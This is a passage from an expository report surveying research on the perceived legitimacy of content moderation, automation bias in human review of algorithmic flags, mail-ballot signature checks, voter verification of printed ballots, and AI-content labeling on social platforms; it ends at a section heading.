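Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested four ways of deciding whether Facebook should remove a post: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts, or a jury of users. They started with 58 real posts, asked 56 people which should come down, and chose nine that divided opinion, covering incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. 93 US Facebook users each saw four decisions, one from each kind of decision maker. The researchers randomly chose which posts each user saw, within limits, and whether each post stayed up or came down.

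After each decision, participants rated their satisfaction with it, their trust in the decision maker, whether the decision maker could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The five ratings were added into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

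Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the largest gap between decision makers. One of the five questions is about satisfaction with the decision, which guarantees some connection, but Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analyzed each question separately. They had expected juries to score higher than experts, but experts scored higher. Many participants worried that ordinary users would impose their own views.

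At the end, participants compared the four directly. The percentages in each column total more than 100 because some people named more than one.

| Who decides | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

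Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, yet more named it least trustworthy than most trustworthy. Its critics said it couldn't follow the nuances of language or performed badly. A quarter of those who trusted it most did so on the condition that its makers had built it fairly. An election office that advertises its software as unbiased therefore answers only part of what people want to know.

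A much larger experiment found that it mattered even less whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (*Common sense or censorship*, 2021) recruited 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, matched to each country's internet users. Each person read a post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either an employee with a common first name or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either gave no explanation, linked to the site's guidelines, or named the offense.

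Whether the moderator was a person or an algorithm made no detectable difference to ratings of fairness, trust or legitimacy. With a sample this large, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of more than about a third of a point on the seven-point scales. Only ratings of transparency differed. When the notice gave no explanation, participants rated the algorithm 4.90 and the employee 4.66, even though the two notices were identical apart from the moderator's identity. They saw the algorithm as more transparent without having been told any more about its decision. When the notice named the offense, the gap disappeared (5.26 for the algorithm and 5.33 for the employee).

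Explanations had few other benefits. Naming the offense made the process seem more transparent, but no fairer. Compared with giving no explanation, linking to the guidelines lowered trust and the perceived fairness of the removal by roughly a quarter of a point, mainly when the moderator was an algorithm. Perhaps people see a link to a long list of rules as an excuse for not giving a reason.

People's judgments of a removal depended more on the content than on who removed it. In the United States, they rated removing hate speech 1.24 points fairer than removing profanity. The more people agreed with a post, the less legitimate they found its removal. Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, found that the penalty matters too. Their 200 American participants rated a warning for a sexist or racist post at about 4.2 out of 5 for fairness,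 but a permanent ban at about 3.7. For posts about terrorism, they rated a ban at least as fair as a warning.

In an experiment with 1,586 people, *Who Can Say What* (Weber, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) found that bystanders thought a removal was less fair if the removed user complained publicly about free speech.

The third main experiment was conducted outside the West. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports a survey of 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. It varied who moderated a post (algorithms, human moderators, government agencies or civil society groups), whether users could contest the decision, and whether the outcome matched what the participant wanted. Agreement with the outcome raised perceived legitimacy most consistently in both countries. The moderator's identity and the right to contest had small direct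 effects, and only in Indonesia.

When participants agreed with an algorithm's decision, the chance to contest it helped, and legitimacy was highest. When they disagreed, legitimacy fell sharply. Tyler's theory predicts instead that fair procedures matter most to people who lose. One possible explanation is that an appeal process raises expectations, which may make an unwelcome decision more disappointing. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that people who have a say expect to get what they want. The TikTok researchers did not test this explanation.

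### Weighing the experiments against the court studies

The moderation experiments randomly assigned outcomes, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than surveys of litigants. In the surveys, people pleased with a result may remember the hearing as fairer than it was. Reviews of many such studies found that ratings of procedures and outcomes correlate at about 0.64.

But the two kinds of research tested different things. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, participants read a short description of who decided. Nobody listened to them or treated them well or badly, so the experiment could not show the effects of voice or respect. An older experiment has the same limitation. Jeffery Mondak told some people that the US Supreme Court followed its procedures scrupulously and found no effect on its legitimacy. MacCoun discounted the result because Mondak had changed only what people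 heard about the Court. That is a fair objection to using the experiment against Tyler, but announcements also only tell people about a procedure, so the experiment is a good guide to their effects.

The subject matter also helps explain the difference. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that procedure matters less to people when they think only one outcome is morally acceptable. Participants who were told that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair no matter how good the trial had been. The posts about race, vaccines and election fraud were chosen because they divide people, so they are likely to provoke moral beliefs of this kind.

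The cases also differ in how well people can judge the outcome. Lind and Kees van den Bos argued that when people can't judge an outcome directly, they judge it by the fairness of the procedure. In their experiments, being heard mattered less if people learned the outcome before the procedure, or knew what others had received. A Facebook user can read a removed post and form her own opinion, but a person injured in a car accident may not know what award would be correct, so she judges by the hearing.

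A voter can't see which signatures the software accepted or rejected, so procedure should affect her opinion of the signature check more than it affected opinions of Facebook's removals. But she can see who won, so her confidence in the whole election may depend on the result in the way the moderation experiments suggest, even if her opinion of the signature check depends on how the office treated her.

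Judging a process by whether you agree with its decisions can be reasonable, since a wrong decision is evidence of a bad process. But the evidence is weak if people disagree about what is right. Suppose a good process gets 90% of contested posts right, a bad one gets 70%, and a user's own opinion on such posts is right 60% of the time. She will disagree with the good process on 42% of posts and with the bad one on 46%. If she starts out thinking the process is equally likely to be good or bad, one disagreement should lower her belief that it is good from 50% to 48%. The participants in these experiments reacted much more strongly than that.

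### Appeals

Contestability goes further than the right to appeal. In the definition Vaccaro and colleagues use, people can "understand, construct, shape and challenge" a system's predictions from within the system. Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes's account under its real-name rule, but he got his name back. Many other Native American users also appealed, but their appeals didn't change the software, which kept suspending people like them. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

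To challenge a single decision, a person has to know that it was made and why. She also needs an affordable way to respond, enough time, and a reviewer who considers new evidence and can reverse the decision. The letters that Texas counties sent to suspected noncitizens met some of these conditions, but voters had to prove the mistake themselves. A later check of passport records corrected far more of the errors, fixing many voters' files at once without anyone having to appeal.

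The platforms' own systems often fall short. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Carolina Are studied activists, sex educators, sex workers and LGBTQ+ users who had tried to recover posts or accounts through automated appeals, and found serious loopholes in the process.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether better appeals would change how people feel about a moderation system. In a large online experiment, they gave people an unfavorable moderation decision and either one of several ways to appeal it or no appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

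The appeals people wrote suggest why. Many contested the particular decision, but others objected to moderation itself, to the use of automation, or to the system's inconsistency. A form for restoring one post can't resolve those complaints. In workshops that Vaccaro and colleagues held in June 2020, people of color, LGBTQ+ people and artists proposed designs that added representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassionate treatment by platforms.

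The online experiment measured feelings, though, and an appeal can be useful even if it makes nobody feel better. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. Of the 500 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 200 appeal, along with 100 whose posts deserved removal. If reviewers restore 90% of the wrongly removed posts and 5% of the others, they will reverse 185 of the 300 decisions, or about 62%. These reversals show that the software made mistakes and correct 180 of them, but 320 wrongly removed posts stay down.

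The software's error rate was 5%, but reviewers reversed 62% of the decisions users appealed. A lower published reversal rate wouldn't show that the software had improved. Suppose the platform makes appealing easier, and 400 wronged users and 1,000 others now appeal. Reviewers reverse 410 of these 1,400 decisions, or 29%. The rate has fallen by more than half, even though the software is the same and the platform has corrected twice as many mistakes.

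When reviewers reverse the software's decisions on appeal, a user should trust the software less than if it had needed no correction, but trust the platform more than if it ran the same software with no appeals. This assumes that the reviewers are usually right. If they mostly repeat the first decision, the reversal rate will be low and few mistakes will be found.

### A hearing that changes nothing

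MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. If people accept decisions because they feel heard and respected, an authority can win acceptance of bad decisions by being polite, which is usually easier than making better ones. Critics who make this argument sometimes use the Marxist term "false consciousness", meaning that people misunderstand a system that works against them.

MacCoun gives an example from a settlement conference in an injury case. The lawyers had already agreed on terms with the judge, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would want her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and seated her in the witness chair. She told her story and accepted the settlement. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest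 their claims.

The woman in the witness chair got to be heard, as she wanted. That has value in itself, and the settlement may have been a good one. She would be mistaken only if she believed her testimony had affected the amount. Similarly, a voter can reasonably appreciate a courteous letter from her election office, but its courtesy is not evidence that the signature software works.

Tyler says he describes what makes people accept authority and takes no side on whether they should. Procedural justice researchers have acknowledged the risk of manipulation for decades. MacCoun thinks researchers can go further without deciding for people what they ought to want. They can measure whether the signs people rely on match how decisions are actually made, and whether people's beliefs about outcomes are accurate. This is close to asking whether their trust is warranted.

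People's preferences among procedures are an uncertain guide because they change. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people favored the procedure most likely to get them a good result, but afterwards they judged it by how well it had treated them. They may have learned from experience what they really cared about, or they may have been making the best of a result they could no longer change. An agency that surveys people only after their cases are over will mostly learn how well they felt it treated them.

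### When fair procedure is evidence that a safeguard works

Defenders of fair procedure reply that it tends to produce better decisions. A person who can speak may supply a fact the decision maker lacked, a neutral reviewer is less likely to favor one side, and others can check a written reason. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy* reports that people value fair procedures partly because they expect them to lead to the truth and to just punishments.

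But it also reports that the strongest effect of fair procedure on the legitimacy of courts was direct, and came mainly from whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about people. Voice and neutrality, which are more likely to improve accuracy, mattered less. So people may respond most to features that are weaker evidence of whether decisions are correct.

Procedures that people consider fair can be less accurate. In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, students preferred a system of opposing advocates, but it gave the decision maker a more slanted set of facts than an investigation by a neutral third party did. In later research, witnesses questioned by advocates shifted their answers toward the side that had called them.

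The visible features of a fair procedure are evidence that a safeguard works when those features can change a decision. Suppose two counties each send a polite letter to every voter whose signature the software flags, explaining the problem and inviting a reply. In one, staff compare the replies with other signatures on file, accept most of the ballots that the software wrongly flagged, and adjust the software when it keeps making the same mistake. In the other, staff file the replies unread. The letters are identical and will probably earn the same trust, but they are evidence of a working safeguard only if voters have some reason to think that staff act on the replies.

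An office can provide that reason by letting people see reversals. This is a credible signal if someone independent hears the appeals, because each mistake then brings more work and embarrassment. A county whose software wrongly flags 5,000 voters would find this process far more painful than one whose software wrongly flags 50, so it is less likely to offer it. Both counties can be courteous equally easily, so courtesy doesn't show which software is more accurate.

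Giving a real hearing to every voter flagged by signature software can show that the office finds and corrects wrongly flagged ballots, but it can't show whether the software stops forgeries, because nobody who forged a ballot successfully will appeal.

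## Why a promised human check can fail

Institutions often reassure the public that a person reviews whatever the machine flags. San Bernardino County says this about its signature software, and federal officials say it about the voters SAVE flags as possible noncitizens. A careful reviewer can make a crude tool acceptable, but one who agrees with every flag corrects none of the wrong ones.

### What the reviewer would have to do

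Suppose software wrongly flags a voter's signature. A reviewer can correct the mistake only if she has evidence beyond the flag, such as older signatures from the same voter, and the time and skill to weigh it. She must also form her own opinion and have the authority to overrule the software. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set similar conditions and add that the reviewer's intentions must fit the role. A reviewer whose manager rewards only speed may approve whatever appears on her screen, even if she meets all the other conditions.

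*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related standard that requires a system to respond to a person's reasons. By that standard, a county clerk who receives only a SAVE flag isn't checking anything, because she has no reasons of her own to apply.

The promised human check also covers only wrong flags. Finding violations the machine missed takes a separate check, such as Washoe County's random sample of accepted signatures.

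### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation. For example, a reviewer might reject a genuine signature because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, a reviewer might let a forgery through because the software accepted it.

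Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured how often people failed to respond to events in a simulated flight task. People who watched the instruments without help responded correctly to 97% of the events. People with a computer that usually alerted them responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found both errors among beginners and experts, and among individuals and teams. Training and instructions didn't prevent the bias, which Parasuraman and Manzey trace partly to how people divide their attention. An office therefore can't solve the problem just by telling its reviewers to be careful.

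Experts can be very susceptible to errors by automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
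|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers simulated the system, and its 30% error rate after a perfect start was unusual, so these figures may not apply to a real clinic.

A larger experiment found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with US Army cadets at West Point. Participants made an identification and then saw the AI's recommendation, which they could adopt or ignore. The public switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct recommendations more often than they accepted wrong ones. This also weakens a human check, because a reviewer who overrules correct flags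 lets violations through.

The two experiments count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the order of steps may explain part of the gap, since people who commit to an answer first can compare it with the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which a person was right, saw a wrong suggestion and changed her mind. This also requires people to answer before they see the suggestion. An election office could collect the same data by having reviewers judge a signature before they learn the software's score.

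### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Workload is one of the better-supported causes. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. Its evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task.

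Reviewers can let more errors through when rejecting a suggestion takes a little extra effort. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which they believed an AI had taken from company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark the error. In many review systems, disagreeing also takes more effort, because a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a justification to dismiss it.

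People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when 1% did, they missed 30%. If reviewers of automated flags behave similarly, they will get worse at catching the software's mistakes as the software improves and makes fewer of them.

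Some forms of accountability reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less of it among people who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Paying people for accuracy is less reliable, since bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

Knowing that a tool makes mistakes might help people catch them. Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes a week before the task, and those skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so skeptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. Adding explanations to the tool's recommendations doesn't reliably help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong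 recommendations.

How often reviewers agree with the machine doesn't show whether they are checking its decisions properly. Suppose two platforms each flag 1,000 accounts as scams, and reviewers at each confirm 950. At one platform, 950 of the accounts really are scams, and careful reviewers have cleared the 50 honest ones. At the other, only 500 are scams, and hurried reviewers confirm 95% of flags whether or not they are correct, so they remove 475 scam accounts and 475 honest ones.

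Both companies can truthfully say that a person reviews every flag and that reviewers agree with the software 95% of the time. To find out which kind of reviewers it has, a company could mix in 100 flags on accounts it knows are honest. Careful reviewers would clear nearly all of them, and hurried reviewers would clear about five.

### Following advice selectively

Reviewers may also defer selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a mock public-sector decision with advice from an algorithm or a human expert, and other information gave them reason to doubt it.

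In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The same was true of the 904 people in the second, but they followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person it concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This did not happen in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating parents who received childcare benefits. Selective following therefore appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it, and civil servants may simply differ from the public.

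Selective review can create inequality that the software didn't cause. Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 voters from each of two groups, and reviewers clear 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. Then 20 voters from the first group lose their ballots, compared with 40 from the second.

### Do oversight rules protect the public or the tool?

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. It also says that these people should be able to stay aware of automation bias.

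*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they make matters worse, because people usually can't provide the required oversight and the requirement makes flawed tools look acceptable. In an experiment Green ran with Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score for criminal defendants still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. When a policy requires human oversight, the agency can answer any criticism of the tool by saying that a human decides. This moves responsibility from those who chose the tool to a frontline worker who can't fix it. USCIS defends SAVE in a similar way, saying that it only supplies a tool and states make the decisions.

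Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the tool. He doesn't propose removing the human.

People do sometimes correct machines. The California counties that used signature software without human review had much higher rejection rates, so reviewers elsewhere were probably accepting genuine ballots that the software would have rejected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Megan Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. This evidence weakens Green's claim that oversight fails, though the judges' return to old habits doesn't show that they were correcting the tool's errors.

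Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people in automated systems can have several jobs besides catching errors, such as treating someone with dignity, giving reasons, taking responsibility or slowing a process down. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which job the human has and to design the system around it.

Their reply is compatible with Green's proposal. An agency may be able to keep a modest promise that a human provides dignity or accountability, but if it says the human catches mistakes, it should be able to show how many the human has caught.

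### How a mail-ballot signature gets checked

In many places, especially large counties, software compares signatures first and sends any that score below its cutoff to a worker. In Jefferson County, Colorado, the worker sees little more than images of the signatures and the voter's printed name (Herndon 2026, *The American Dilemma in Election Administration*). Workers in Florida get at most a few hours of training, far less than forensic handwriting experts, who still sometimes disagree with each other. *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* cites reports that many states expect workers to judge a signature in as little as five seconds.

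Some states require more than one person to reject a ballot. In California two workers must agree, in Washington a three-member board decides, and Texas uses committees of at least five. If two workers would each wrongly reject 30% of the genuine signatures that the software flags, and they judge independently, they will both reject only 9%. If the second goes along with the first, the rate stays at 30%. Herndon doubts that workers are independent, since they have the same training, may share biases and talk to each other. Requiring agreement also lets more forgeries through, because two independent workers who each catch 70% of forgeries will both reject only 49%.

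In the last step, called notice and cure, the office tells the voter about the problem and gives her a chance to fix it. Florida, for example, gives voters a short time to send in an affidavit and identification, according to Space Coast Daily's *New Research Highlights Challenges in Validating Vote-By-Mail Ballots* (2026). Some states don't notify voters at all.

The share of voters who fix, or "cure", a rejected ballot varies widely. Herndon cites research that found cure rates of 20% to 60% across California counties in a typical election, and reports of rates as high as 86% where campaigns in close races helped voters fix their ballots. If reviewers wrongly reject 1,000 genuine signatures, 800 people lose their votes at a 20% cure rate, and 140 do at 86%. Some Pennsylvania counties automatically mail a replacement ballot to voters whose ballots are deficient. Herndon reports that this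 was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the chance that such a voter's vote was counted.

Election offices nationwide rejected more than 580,000 mail ballots in the 2024 general election, and a mismatched or incomplete signature was a reason for about 41% of these. Some mismatches are not reviewer errors. Wilding (2021) matched Florida addresses from 2020 and found that mismatches became more likely as the number of voters in a household rose, which fits election officials' accounts of husbands and wives signing each other's envelopes. These voters are eligible, but the reviewer is right that the signature isn't theirs.

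### Subjective judgments and unequal rejection

Rejection rates vary so much between counties that differences in handwriting alone are unlikely to explain them. In 2025 Los Angeles County rejected 0.36% of mail ballots for mismatched signatures and Fresno County rejected 2%. Herndon calculates that at Fresno's rate, Los Angeles would have rejected 43,130 ballots instead of 7,959. Counties could differ in their software settings, reviewers or success at helping voters fix problems with their ballots, and these figures don't show which of these differences explain the gap.

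Reviewers' politics may also influence their decisions. Herndon reports that Shino and Smith, in *Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots* (2026), found that partisan attitudes can affect whether people accept a signature.

Florida election offices initially rejected mail ballots from younger and minority voters at higher rates in 2020, according to the Miami Herald's *Mail ballots of minority, young voters initially rejected at higher rate*. They were more than three times as likely to initially reject younger voters' ballots for signature problems as older voters'. Most voters whose ballots were initially rejected were able to resolve the problem.

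*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* analyzed ballots from six general elections in Washington State. Counties rejected 1.03% of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames for mismatched signatures, compared with 0.46% for voters with white surnames. The gap was much smaller for ballots rejected as late, where reviewers have no discretion (0.37% compared with 0.30%). Only one Washington county appears to use signature software, so people made nearly all of the signature judgments. But the records show only each ballot's final status, so part of the gap could have arisen at the cure stage, when voters can fix a signature problem.

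The same paper reports an experiment that tried to isolate reviewers' bias. In it, 1,797 Washington residents who were not election workers judged 24 pairs of signatures. One person had written both signatures in each pair, so every pair was valid. The researchers randomly assigned the signers Hispanic or white names. Participants accepted 60.5% of the pairs with white names and 55.0% of those with Hispanic names. Overall, they wrongly rejected about four in ten pairs, far more than real election offices do.

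The 5.5-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance variation among the 1,797 participants. But it comes from only 9 signatures with Hispanic names and 15 with white names. If a few of the 9 signers wrote less consistently, the same gap could appear without any bias. Participants with stronger anti-immigrant attitudes accepted fewer of the Hispanic signatures but not fewer of the white ones, which is better evidence that the names mattered.

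Herndon, who was also the lead researcher on the Washington paper, found that non-white voters in California had their ballots rejected up to four times as often as white voters, largely because they tend to be younger. Young voters have had less practice at signing consistently and less experience of voting by mail. The Washington surname comparison did not adjust for age, so this finding makes it weaker evidence of bias but doesn't rule bias out. In another of Herndon's experiments, with nearly 800 white undergraduates, those who most favored their own racial group were more likely to accept signatures with white names and reject the others.

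*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* suggests that automatic verification could reduce this subjectivity, but warns that little is known about how accurate the proprietary programs are. Software that ignores names can't react to them, but it can still flag young voters' signatures more often, and those signatures then go to the same reviewers.

### The voter as the human check

Ballot-marking devices, the touch-screen machines that print a voter's choices, depend on the voter to check the printout. If hackers make a machine print a different choice and the voter doesn't notice, a later audit of the paper will count the wrong choice. Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review*, explain that risk-limiting audits, which hand-check samples of paper ballots, rely on voters having verified those ballots.

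The University of Michigan study *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* directly tested whether voters catch errors on their printed ballots, and they missed over 93% of them. In 2019, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two Ann Arbor libraries, using real voting machines altered to change one of 13 contests on every printed ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy the machines were to use. An observer recorded whether each participant looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

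| What participants got | Number of people | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the ballot scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
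| A written list of candidates to vote for, plus the official-record reminder | 13 | 100% | 39% |
| The same list, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Of the 30 people who passed the sign, 11 didn't notice it. Prompts worked better after the ballot was printed, and best when people also had something written to compare it with. Only that combination raised reporting by a statistically significant amount, and the groups were small. In a real election, a voter could get a similar benefit by bringing a sample ballot filled in at home.

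Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured separately how many people examine their printed ballots and how many of those notice changes. They gave 108 people in Houston a list of candidates to vote for and altered their printouts, changing either one contest or 40% of them. Only 25 people examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 (76%) caught a change. With so few people, the true share could be from about 57% to 89%. Reminders in the text and from the experimenter raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. Of people with a five-contest ballot, 33% looked, compared with 14% of people with a 40-contest ballot.

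Kortum and colleagues conclude that voters can find errors on their ballots but mostly don't try. Bernhard and colleagues' results are less hopeful, because only about one in six people who looked without being prompted told a poll worker about the error. Written lists probably explain much of the difference. Everyone in Kortum's Houston study had a list of whom to vote for, while most people in Bernhard's Ann Arbor study had to remember 13 choices.

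The share of voters who notice an altered ballot determines whether officials would have any warning. Suppose a contest has a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place, so the leader is ahead by 10 votes in each. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so a hacker needs about five altered ballots per polling place to go uncorrected. If a share r of voters catch the error, the hacker has to alter 5 ÷ (1 − r) ballots, and 5r ÷ (1 − r) voters complain. That is about one complaint for every three polling places at the unprompted rate of 6.6%, and about 30 complaints per polling place at 86%.

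Officials also have to take complaints seriously. Of the 44 people in Ann Arbor who wrote that their printout had changed, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A poll worker can't tell whether the voter or the machine made the error, because only the voter knows what she chose. Bernhard and colleagues therefore recommend that officials track how often voters report errors, so that they notice a rise across many polling places.

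The paper record still reassured people who hadn't checked it. Twelve participants wrote that it comforted them or that they would only feel comfortable voting on paper. Nine of the twelve hadn't noticed that their own record was wrong.

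## How partial labeling changes trust in unlabeled content

Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X now label many images and videos made with AI. These labels affect how people judge both labeled and unlabeled posts. Someone who has just scrolled past three pictures marked "AI-generated" may assume that an unmarked fourth is a real photograph. Whether that assumption is warranted depends on how many AI-made pictures the platform fails to label, which users rarely check.

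### How platforms decide what to label

The simplest way to label AI content is to ask the uploader. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of four platforms in August 2026. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube required creators to disclose realistic AI content, while X offered a label but didn't require it. Instagram's requirement covers realistic video and audio but not images. Uploaders can lie or forget, and some studies find that labeled posts get less engagement, which gives uploaders a reason not to disclose.

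On December 2, 2026, Instagram announced that it will stop recommending creators who don't label realistic AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). It admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators request a review. Because Instagram has to detect the AI content first, the penalty will affect careless creators more than those who hide their use of AI.

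The second method uses provenance data, a record of how a file was made that an AI tool writes into the file. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record. An older one, from the news industry's standards body IPTC, uses an ordinary metadata field. A screenshot removes both, and platforms don't always read them. In March 2026, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but recognized only OpenAI's version of C2PA, not Google's. Platforms also delete most of this data from uploaded files, so someone who downloads a video and posts it elsewhere may be posting it without this data.

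A watermark is part of the picture or sound, either a visible logo, which people can often crop out or erase, or a hidden pattern such as Google's SynthID. Hidden patterns seem to last longer. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files from the platforms, Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still recognize files that had lost their other markers. But a hidden watermark helps only if the AI tool adds one and the platform can check for it. Since August 2, 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required many AI companies to offer public detectors. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, examined 13 companies in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven seemed to have no detector, and only one of the detectors recognized every image from its own company's tool.

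The last method is a classifier, software that looks for signs of AI in the content itself. It can work on files with no markers, but it misses some AI content and flags some real content. In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling videos when its systems detect significant realistic AI use that the creator has not disclosed, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Creators can remove the label unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA data showing that AI generated all of it. This protects people whose real footage the software mislabels, but it also helps people who remove the markers from a fake before posting it.

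### What to infer from a missing label

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 items, of which 200 are AI-made, and the platform labels 30% of those, or 60. It never labels a real item by mistake. That leaves 940 unlabeled items, of which 140 are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made is 140/940, or about 15%. In general, if a share p of items is AI-made and the platform labels a share c of those, then:

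chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are AI-made and unlabeled, and the bottom is the share of all items that are unlabeled.

| Share of AI-made items labeled (c) | Chance if 20% of items are AI-made | Chance if 50% of items are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |

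A missing label is weak evidence that an item is not AI-made when 30% of AI-made items are labeled, and strong evidence when 90% are. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the item is AI-made by 1 − c, where c is the share of AI-made items that are labeled. That factor is 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

False labels hardly change this result. If the platform also mislabeled 5% of the 800 real items, the chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made would rise only from 14.9% to 15.6%. But the labels would be much less reliable, because 40 of the 100 labeled items would be real.

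A bigger problem is that the formula treats all AI-made items alike. Suppose 40 of the 200 AI-made items are deceptive fakes whose makers have removed every marker, so all 60 labels are on harmless items. The fakes are 4% of the whole feed but 40 of the 940 unlabeled items, or 4.3%. If the platform labeled all 160 harmless items, the fakes would be 40 of 840 unlabeled items, or 4.8%. An unlabeled item would then be much less likely to be AI-made than an item picked from the whole feed, but slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake.

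### How many AI-made items get a label

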